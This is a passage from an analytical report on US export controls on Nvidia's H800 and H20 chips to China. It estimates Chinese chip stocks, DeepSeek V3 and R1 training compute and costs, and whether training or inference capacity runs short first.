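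Li also saw an advantage in the shortage. Some of Baidu's cloud customers still wanted to train their own models, and he said the restrictions would slow those efforts. He expected them to build on ERNIE instead.

All three companies expected their cloud customers to feel the shortage, and two of them said their own models were safe for now. A company with a fixed stock of chips can train its own models on the ones it stops renting out, so companies that rented their computing, including start-ups training models, would run short first. A start-up could protect itself by buying its own chips. 01.AI, a model developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had enough chips for the next 18 months, according to Bloomberg.

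Counting from November 2023, the 18 months end in May 2025, and Baidu's one to two years end between November 2024 and November 2025. These dates fall within Grunewald's estimated window for the H800 ban, October 2024 to April 2026. However, executives have good reason to sound calm on an earnings call, and neither Lau nor Li said how large the next models would be, which largely determines how long a stock of chips lasts.

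### Who held the chips

No public source breaks down the stock by owner, but a company's spending puts an upper limit on how many chips it could have bought. Tencent (2023) reported that its operating capital spending rose more than fivefold in the third quarter of 2023, to 6.6 billion yuan, because of investment in GPUs and servers. Epoch AI cites a price of about 2 million yuan for a server with eight H800s. Even if Tencent had spent all 6.6 billion yuan on these servers, it would have bought about 26,400 chips, less than half of Nvidia's estimated H800 sales that quarter.

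The evidence on ByteDance is weaker. TechPowerUp relayed a Chinese report that the company had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023, a mix of A100s and H800s. If they were all H800s at $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. Kuaishou, which runs a video app, had 10,000 A800s, according to an analyst's note that Bloomberg cited.

These figures also cast doubt on the reports, which Heim and Huang mentioned, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H800s. That would be 43% of the H800s Nvidia sold, an implausible share for a small lab when four of China's largest internet companies were buying as many chips as they could.

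Dividing the stock among companies greatly reduces the largest training run any one lab can do. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example, a run of 90 days at 35% of peak speed. The second and third rows are hypothetical, and the 30% is the share left for training if 70% of a company's chips are serving users.

| Chips available for one run | Number | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
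| Every H800 sold to China | 116,423 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| A quarter of them, held by one company | 29,106 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% of that company's chips | 8,732 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Kuaishou's A800s | 10,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| One cluster of DeepSeek's size | 2,048 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |

The figure in the first row is 57 times the figure in the last, and no Chinese lab could have come near it. Even a company with tens of thousands of chips may have them spread across several data centres and need many of them for advertising, video recommendations or cloud customers. Kuaishou's A800s could in principle have completed a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about 35 days, but Kuaishou wanted the chips for building AI into its video platform.

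A lab also needs to connect its chips on one fast network. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but it installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues.

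## What DeepSeek trained on H800s, and what it shows

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade and bought its own chips before the United States restricted any. In 2021 High-Flyer built a cluster of 10,000 A100s (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*). Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned as many by mid-2022, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023.

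The engineers designed the A100 cluster to be cheap, and it cost about half as much as Nvidia's standard design. They used the version of the chip that fits a standard expansion slot, which multiplied matrices at 83% of the speed of the chips in Nvidia's own servers, and they needed 122 network switches instead of the 1,320 in Nvidia's design. The eight chips in each server shared a single network card, which was enough for the small models of 2021 but left each chip about 3 GB a second for traffic to other servers, compared with 50 GB in DeepSeek's later H800 cluster.

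10,000 A100s have about the same peak computing speed as 3,200 H100s, which is more than that of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. V3's training would still have run badly on the A100s, because it constantly moved data between servers and relied on 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 doesn't support.

### The size of the V3 run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use require arithmetic, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives:

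6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This rule ignores the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues include it and get 250 billion FLOP per token instead of 222 billion, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), a paper from outside DeepSeek, estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by applying general scaling formulas to the model.

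The main stage of training, on raw text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. On 2,048 chips, that is 1,301 hours, or 54 days. DeepSeek's hardware paper reports a rate of 272.8 billion tokens a day, which also works out to 54 days. Two shorter stages, one to let the model handle longer text and one to make it a useful assistant, brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days.

These figures imply that each H800 performed about 385 trillion useful operations a second, 39% of its 16-bit peak. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, performed about as well as V3 or worse, although Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times V3's figure. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text,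 about 15 trillion tokens. Nearly all of the 11-fold difference therefore comes from the design of the model, and DeepSeek's H800s did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as Meta's H100s.

### How the design coped with slow links

V3 needs so little arithmetic because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 61 layers divide their parameters into blocks called experts. A small scoring step, the router, sends each token to only eight of 256 experts, and one more expert processes every token.

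This reduces the arithmetic but requires more data to move between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back at every such layer. DeepSeek found that moving the data took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had done these two steps in sequence, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting for data.

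To cut traffic between servers, DeepSeek restricted the router so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. Each server holds 32 of the 256 experts. A token crosses the network once for each server it is sent to, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips within that server. If one crossing takes time t, a token with experts on eight servers would need 8t, and the restriction limits this to 4t. The method works because NVLink is about four times as fast as the network on an H800, and it would be nine times as fast on an H100. Labs with unrestricted chips can benefit too, since the network between their servers is usually no faster.

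DeepSeek ran most of the remaining data transfers during calculation. It divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds batches of text in from both ends, so a chip can calculate on one batch while it exchanges data for another. DualPipe uses extra memory because it needs two copies of the model's parameters. Chips still waited while the pipeline filled and emptied, but only for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

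DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H800 can in theory multiply these twice as fast, and they take up half the space in memory and on the network. The danger is rounding error, for two reasons:

- An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so a single very large value can force the software to round all the others coarsely. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model, so that an outlier affects only its own group.
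- The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test. DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms.

In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, was within 0.25% of the 16-bit result when 8-bit numbers were used. The H100 has the same weakness in addition, and leading American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

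DeepSeek's choice most specific to the H800 was not to split single multiplications across chips. Together, the workarounds seem to have made up for most of what Nvidia removed. CSIS interprets a remark by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, to mean that a lab needs two or four times as much computing with the H800 as with the H100, but V3's 39% does not fit a penalty that large.

Some of the savings came from V2, an earlier model that DeepSeek released in May 2024. V2 had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion of them per token. V3 has nearly three times as many parameters but needs 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token. V2 also introduced a way to compress the data a model keeps in memory about the conversation so far. V3 stores 70 KB per token, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 KB, so the same memory can hold about seven times as much conversation. The compression helps inference more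 than training.

### R1's reinforcement learning

R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with further training in reasoning. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model attempts each mathematics or coding problem 16 times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. No person has to write solutions, and the model gets a strong signal from problems it rarely solves. DeepSeek first used this method alone to train an experimental version, R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

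The successful runs were small. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 took another 80 hours on the same number, less than 12 days together. Including the preparation of training data, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's. DeepSeek had first tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100s.

The first version of the R1 paper did not mention computing. Patel and colleagues argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because the figure would reveal more chips than the company wanted to admit. DeepSeek published the hardware and cost that September with the *Nature* version, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1 had used a quarter as many chips as V3. This weakens the accusation but does not settle it, because the figures cover only the runs that produced the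 two models. A Reuters report carried by CTV News called the publication DeepSeek's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, although An and colleagues had described all 10,000 a year earlier.

Reinforcement learning depends on generating long answers quickly, and DeepSeek was further behind in this. Zhao and colleagues calculate that chips linked at 50 GB a second can generate at most 67 tokens a second for one user of V3. The limit would be about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 GB a second. Nvidia could never sell that system to China. An answer of 32,768 tokens, the longest DeepSeek allowed for most of R1-Zero's training, would take at least eight minutes at the lower speed and 27 seconds at the higher. These are theoretical limits, and a lab can generate thousands of answers at once. But training on one batch of answers has to finish before the improved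 model can generate the next, so slow generation slows learning.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated its costs by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The table's day counts for V3's two short stages are based on the assumption that both stages used the whole cluster.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Chips | Days | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, training on raw text | 2,664,000 | 2,048 | 54 | $5,328,000 |
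| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2,048 | 2.4 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | 2,048 | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 512 | 8.3 | $202,000 |
| Data for R1 | 5,000 | – | – | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 512 | 3.3 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | | | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to V3's $5.6 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that R1's $294,000 is on top of this, because R1 starts from the finished V3 base model.

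Building V3 from scratch would have cost far more than $5.6 million. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 to $35,000 per H800, the 2,048 chips alone would cost $51–72 million. DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and all experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Staff are another cost, and Patel and colleagues note that a team spent several months developing the memory-saving method from V2.

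A less obvious omission concerns V3's post-training, when V3 learned reasoning from the outputs of an internal R1-series model. If training that model took anything like the 147,000 GPU-hours that R1 took, the table's 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training cannot include it.

DeepSeek has not published how much computing its experiments used, but at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took up between 9.6% and 22.6% of research and development computing. If V3's final run took a similar share, DeepSeek would have used 12 to 29 million GPU-hours in total, equivalent to 1,400 to 3,300 H800s running continuously for a year. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover all the models a company released over a period, and DeepSeek released several in 2024.

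### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues made the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total chip stock. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Some commentators misreported this as 50,000 H100s, which would have far more computing power. The table uses the breakdown that CSIS attributes to SemiAnalysis.

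| Chip | Estimated number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 |

This estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and only parts of it are well supported. DeepSeek itself described the A100s and 2,048 of the H800s. Ten thousand H800s would be about 9% of those Nvidia sold to China, a large but believable share for a company that had already bought 10,000 A100s. The H20 figure may include chips that had not arrived, because Patel and colleagues referred to orders. The H100s are the most doubtful part because DeepSeek could not have bought them legally.

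Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. The two companies used their chips for trading, research and serving users as well as training, and kept them in several places. This could explain why DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 H800s, even if it owned 10,000.

### The allegation of banned chips

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began. The official also accused DeepSeek of using shell companies to get around the rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official gave no public evidence, but DeepSeek and Nvidia would have had reason to deny such purchases.

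The design of V3 is good evidence that DeepSeek trained it on H800s. DeepSeek's engineers avoided splitting multiplications across chips and fitted the routing to a fourfold difference in link speed, which they would have had less reason to do with H100s. Nvidia's records also support this. The Standard reports that in January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited documents from 2024 about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. He described the help as normal support for what then looked like a legitimate customer. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that the help concerned the use of H800s.

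The records are weaker evidence for the number of GPU-hours. Moolenaar's letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quotes Nvidia praising an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", which is almost word for word a phrase in DeepSeek's V3 report, so Nvidia may have been repeating what DeepSeek had published. The letter also states that DeepSeek runs on Nvidia chips "restricted from export to China", but the H800 has been restricted since October 2023, so this does not show that DeepSeek bought anything illegally.

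None of this proves that DeepSeek used only H800s. CSIS mentions Chinese media reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cover more recent allegations about smuggled Blackwell chips, but these concern a later model.

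Hidden H100s would not mean that V3's training run was much larger than DeepSeek reported. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, so a run with ten times the reported compute would have required about 150 trillion tokens of text, far more than labs were using at the time. But hidden H100s could have given DeepSeek much more compute for the experiments behind V3.

### Did the controls backfire?

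Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. It said that American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers who cannot buy more have to find better methods. It added that once China can also make leading chips, the country will have both the hardware and the more efficient software.

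Two months earlier, in *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had made a different case against the controls. They argued that limits on hardware become less effective over time because better software keeps making weaker chips more useful. Their main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which was trained on H20s, rather than any DeepSeek model. If they are right, the controls are futile. Brookings makes the stronger claim that the controls help China, which is true only if Chinese labs made better models with weaker chips than they would have made with stronger ones.

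DeepSeek's papers offer some support for Brookings. Zhao and colleagues present several features of V3 as responses to the H800's limits. V3 also took 11 times less computing to train than Llama 3.1 405B, a model five months older. At the long-term rate that RAND cites, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, five months of progress would account for a reduction of only 1.5 times. But Llama is a poor benchmark for American efficiency, because Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish how much computing their comparable models took to train.

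DeepSeek was not very short of good chips. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it and calculated as fast as the H100. RAND argues that if the US government had closed this gap in its controls sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose arithmetic is 6.7 times slower. By that measure, V3's main training stage would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s, or 54 days on about 13,700 of them. V3 therefore shows what a good lab can do under mild restrictions, and is only weak evidence that strict controls would backfire. Strict controls might still not have stopped DeepSeek, since a company with enough money could have bought 13,700 H20s.

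DeepSeek's interest in efficiency also began before the controls. High-Flyer halved the cost of its A100 cluster in 2021, when it could still buy any chip Nvidia made. American companies have the same incentive, because more efficient training lets them build a better model for the same money. RAND cites their smaller, cheaper models as examples. The techniques that Gupta and colleagues credit for Tencent's success include a number format from Google and a software library from Microsoft, and neither company was short of computing power.

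CSIS and RAND both add that labs with more chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries too. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and xAI's Memphis cluster had 200,000 H100s, nearly 100 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Shared methods therefore help the United States stay ahead, but they do not help it keep China below a fixed level of capability.

RAND's most direct challenge to Brookings is that finding ways to save computing itself takes computing, because researchers have to try many ideas to find one that works. If scarcity did more than abundance to make labs efficient, RAND argues, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. DeepSeek had one of the largest stocks of chips in China before the controls began, and it used those A100s to prepare for R1. Having those chips early may have contributed as much to its efficiency as the later shortage did.

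CSIS also asks how far China would have got without the controls. Nvidia could sell every AI chip it made from 2022 onwards, so chips that did not go to China mostly went to American companies. Lifting the controls would have given Chinese labs more computing power and American labs less. This is the right comparison, but nobody can measure it, and CSIS's suggestion that China might already be ahead without the controls is speculation. On the available evidence, the controls influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is little reason to think they made its models better than more chips would have.

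### Which shortages V3 and R1 rule out

V3 and R1 are the clearest evidence against a delay in training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on chips from a familiar supplier, without returning to an earlier checkpoint, and R1's successful runs took less than two weeks. The papers do not give DeepSeek's planned dates, so training may have started late, but there is no sign that a chip shortage interrupted or spoiled the training of either model.

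DeepSeek could have done a larger run than V3 on the same chips. At the same efficiency, its 2,048 H800s could have completed a run about 1.7 times as large in 90 days. DeepSeek stopped after 54 days, so its chips did not impose a hard limit on V3's size. However, DeepSeek blamed regulation for the small size of its cluster. With the 16,384 chips that its network could hold, it could have done a run eight times as large in the same 54 days. DeepSeek did not say in its hardware paper whether it would have used the extra chips for a larger model, a faster run or something else. Having fewer chips may therefore have led DeepSeek to plan a smaller run, but V3 does not show that it did.

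It is harder to assess whether a lack of chips limited DeepSeek's research, because neither paper reports how many experiments it ran. Patel and colleagues mention job advertisements that promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. This suggests that researchers had plenty, though a company trying to recruit would want to give that impression. Zhao and colleagues explain that they tested new techniques on small models first because thorough tests at full size would have cost too much, but labs with far more chips do the same. DeepSeek could have trained both models exactly as it described and still have abandoned many experiments for lack of computing power.

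DeepSeek probably had too little computing power to serve everyone who wanted to use its models, and nothing in the papers contradicts this. After R1's release, it suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of computing power far more likely. DeepSeek also served V3 and R1 on H800s, with each chip generating about 1,850 tokens a second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). At 20 tokens a second per person, a cluster as large as the one that trained V3 could answer about 190,000 people at once, not counting the chips needed to process their questions. By 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

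## The H20: weak for training, strong for inference

After the October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a TPP 1.3% below the level that required exporters to notify BIS. ChinaTalk puts the H20's arithmetic speed at about 15% of the speed of the H200, an improved H100 that Nvidia was then selling elsewhere. The rule did not limit memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia kept those at least as good as the H100's.

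### Slow at pretraining, quick at generating text

In pretraining, a chip uses each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed determines how long training takes. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s take about 87 days to complete a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same number of H20s, also at 40% of peak, would need 586 days, and finishing in 87 days would take about 13,400 of them.

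The H20 may do somewhat better than this, because a slow processor seldom has to wait for data. It can stay busy with only about 160 operations for every byte that passes through its links, compared with 1,100 for the H100 and 2,470 for the H800. If the H20 reached 60% of its peak instead of 40%, 8,900 chips would be enough. However, a lab would have to coordinate several times as many chips as it would with H100s or H800s, which could offset some of this gain.

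Generating text depends more on memory. Take again a model with 70 billion parameters that fill 70 GB, and suppose each user's conversation takes up another 1 GB. In one step, the chip reads everything in its memory and produces one token for every user. The step lasts as long as the slower of two processes:

reading time = memory in use / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = users × 2 × (70 × 10⁹) / arithmetic speed

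The table gives the resulting upper limits with 16-bit arithmetic, ignoring the time chips spend exchanging data.

| Set-up | Users, H20 | Tokens a second, H20 | Users, H100 | Tokens a second, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, one user | 1 | 56 | 1 | 47 |
| One chip, memory full | 26 | 1,060 | 10 | 420 |
| Eight chips sharing one copy of the model, memory full | 698 | 8,460 | 570 | 23,900 |

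The H20 is 19% faster than the H100 for a single user, close to the 20% advantage that IFP quotes from SemiAnalysis. When each chip is fully loaded, one H20 generates 2.5 times as much text as one H100 because it has room for more conversations. With eight chips, both systems can hold hundreds of users, but the H20s are limited by arithmetic speed, and the H100s generate 2.8 times as much text. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double the H20s' figure in the last row but leave the H100s' unchanged, because the H100s would still be limited by how fast they can read memory.

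The H20 can beat the H100, but not in every setup. Long conversations favour the H20 because they fill memory. Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that compressing the conversation, as DeepSeek does, reduces the advantage of the H20's large memory in shorter conversations. The H20 is also slow to read a question before answering it. A chip can process all the words of the question together, so arithmetic is again the limit. A question of 10,000 tokens would take an H100 at least 1.4 seconds and an H20 9.5 seconds.

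Measurements on real systems fit this pattern. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the H20 with the H800 while training models of up to 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. At rental prices of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, the H20 generated 2.72 times as much text per dollar, while the H800 did 3.12 times as much training per dollar. These figures imply that one H20 generated text 95% as fast as an H800, but that it took 8.9 H20s to train as fast as one H800. The H800's peak arithmetic speed is only 6.7 times the H20's, so using many weak chips seems to have slowed training further.

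Which chip is faster also depends on the task. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. On mathematics problems with long answers, the H20s took 49–79% as long as the H800s. On a game with dozens of turns, where the model must process a growing history, the H800s took as little as 53% as long as the H20s.

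### How many China bought

By ChinaTalk's count, China bought about 1,495,000 H20s up to April 2025, or 224,000 H100e. That is slightly more computing power than all the A100s, A800s and H800s it had bought before, about 217,000 H100e.

Production and revenue figures support this count. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them for China. According to its results, Nvidia then sold $4.6 billion worth between late January and 9 April 2025. At the average price of $12,000 that IFP uses, that is about 380,000 chips, which brings the total to about 1.4 million.

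The same chips had the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e figure, which measures arithmetic. China's capacity to generate text therefore grew far more than its capacity to pretrain models during the 15 months the H20 was on sale.

### The licence requirement of April 2025 and its reversal

By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. IFP calculated that this meant about 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double China's stock, and argued that existing rules already prohibited many of the sales. US rules forbid supplying chips for a "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system that performs at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed. To stay below it, the three companies would have had to split their orders among almost 500 separate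 clusters.

The US government gave a similar reason when it imposed the licence requirement on 9 April. Nvidia (2025) told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

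The policy changed within four months. The government began reviewing licence applications in late July and had approved some by Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August. Officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but had not yet put this into a regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that the arrangement would also cover AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Nvidia had shipped nothing under the new licences, but thought it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased.

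Nvidia eventually earned only about $60 million from those licences, according to its February 2026 annual report, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. At $12,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 0.3% of what China already had. The reversal therefore added almost nothing to China's supply of computing power, and April 2025 is the better date for the end of significant legal H20 sales.

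### Models trained on weaker chips

The best-known model linked to the H20 is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. *Hunyuan-Large* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens. The team's formula, which allows about 9.6 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of six, puts training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as DeepSeek's V3 run. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 88.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 85.2% for Llama 3.1 405B.

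Tencent's paper on Hunyuan-Large does not name the chips used to train the model. Gupta and colleagues found the H20 mentioned in the notes accompanying the published code and concluded that Tencent had trained the whole model on H20s. But IFP observes that the instructions in those notes cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pretraining. Gupta and colleagues could use the code itself only to narrow the hardware down to Nvidia data-centre chips from the A100's generation onwards. Tencent also had one of China's largest stocks of H800s and had said it would reserve its best chips for training. There is good evidence that Tencent fine-tuned Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but weaker evidence that it pretrained the model on them.

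Pretraining on H20s would have been feasible. At 40% of peak speed, the run would have taken 90 days on about 7,600 H20s, which would have cost roughly $91 million. IFP estimated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to complete the run on fewer than 2,700 chips, the threshold for the supercomputer rule.

Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, has published more about its hardware. In *Every FLOP Counts*, Ant Group's Ling Team (2025) describes pretraining Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters and 28.8 billion in use per token, on 9 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much as V3. Ant used five kinds of chip, which it identifies only by letter:

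| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Memory | Yuan per hour | Nvidia chip with similar figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 | None of those sold to China |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 | None of those sold to China |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 | A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 | H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | H20 |

Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan with chip D and 5.08 million, or 20% less, with a "lower-specification hardware system" that it does not identify. At the listed prices, chip D would have been working at about 21% of its peak speed, and chip E would have had to reach 36% to achieve the lower cost. That is plausible for a chip that rarely waits for data. However, Ant lists the chips in order of availability and E comes last, so Ling-Plus is better evidence that a lab can train on a mixture of chips than that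 it can rely on H20s. Moving between types of chip also risked changing the results noticeably, because small differences in precision could build up over a long run.

Neither model used nearly as much training compute as the largest American runs. At 40% of peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 90 days on 1.1 million H20s, nearly three-quarters of all the H20s in China.

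### How inference chips came to serve training

When BIS set its thresholds in 2023, a chip that was poor at pretraining was of limited use for making a leading model. Reinforcement learning changed this, because much of it is inference. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic. But Somala notes that chips typically reach about 10% of peak speed when generating text, compared with 30–50% in training. If training runs at 40%, generation takes up 57% of the chip time.

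The share can be much higher in practice. Alibaba used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, its coding product, on more than 3,000 GPUs. It assigned five GPUs to generation for every one that updated the model. Even so, Gao and colleagues report that the training GPUs were idle for up to 62% of an iteration until enough attempts had finished.

H20s can do much of this work, freeing better chips. Suppose a lab has 6,000 H800s for reinforcement learning in mathematics and divides them in the same proportion, with 5,000 generating answers. Measurements by Yan and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues imply that an H20 generates mathematical answers between 0.42 and 0.95 times as fast as an H800. The lab would therefore need between 5,300 and 11,900 H20s to take over the generation, which would free the 5,000 H800s for pretraining.

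The H20s do not have to be in the same building as the training chips. *StreamRL* (2025) kept training on H800s and moved generation to 32 H20s in a separate cloud data centre, which gave 23–31% more output for the same hardware cost. Only the updated model has to be sent between the two sites, and even for a 72-billion-parameter model this took less than 2% of the time.

Inference chips can also generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for later models to learn from. Almost 1.5 trillion of Hunyuan-Large's 7 trillion training tokens were synthetic. Tencent used models to write instructions, make them harder, answer them and filter out bad answers. A thousand H20s, each with its memory full and running the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, could generate 1.5 trillion tokens in about 16 days. Tencent would have needed longer because it discarded some answers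 and generated several for certain questions, but this was still a small job compared with the pretraining run. Reinforcement learning is a stronger reason to think that the H20 mattered for training.

Under the licence requirement, a lab that wanted to expand reinforcement learning had to take H20s away from serving users, use its H800s or find other chips. Losing access to an inference chip can therefore limit research or slow the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

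### Does training or inference run short first?

Heim and Huang argued in January 2025 that export controls rarely stop a single training run but can more easily hold back a whole industry. A company can usually gather enough chips for one important run, but serving a growing number of users takes more chips every month. They expected the controls to raise Chinese companies' costs, limit how widely they could offer their models and slow their growth.

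DeepSeek's restrictions on users after R1's release fit this prediction, though a sudden rush of users can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips. But the rules then in force blocked the best training chips and allowed a very good inference chip. Heim and Huang recognised this, calling the H20 highly capable for deployment and urging the government to address it. Their prediction applies better to the period after April 2025 than to the 15 months before.

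Even then, the effect on inference could be slow to appear. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60–70% of a current chip's inference performance, so stockpiled chips remain useful for inference long after they are too slow for leading training runs. By this reasoning, a chip shortage should affect training before inference.

Nick Corvino reached a similar conclusion for ChinaTalk in 2026 by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs. He put inference at 237,000 H100e running continuously. Since he assumed that installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, this requires about 431,000 H100e. For training, he started from the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, raised the figure by half for suspected underreporting, and estimated how many runs and experiments China's labs carry out. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours a year.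 He assumed that training clusters work four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, which gives:

298 million hours / 2,336 hours per chip ≈ 128,000 H100e

This is less than a third of the inference figure, but Corvino thinks training is the tighter constraint because it needs the best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. He thinks China may have plenty of computing power for inference and still be unable to train its next models as fast as it would like.

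The four-month assumption is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because labs short of training chips would presumably keep them training for most of the year. If the clusters spent ten months training, the same work would need only about 51,000 H100e. Corvino acknowledges that chips may switch to inference between runs, but then some of them also belong in his inference total.

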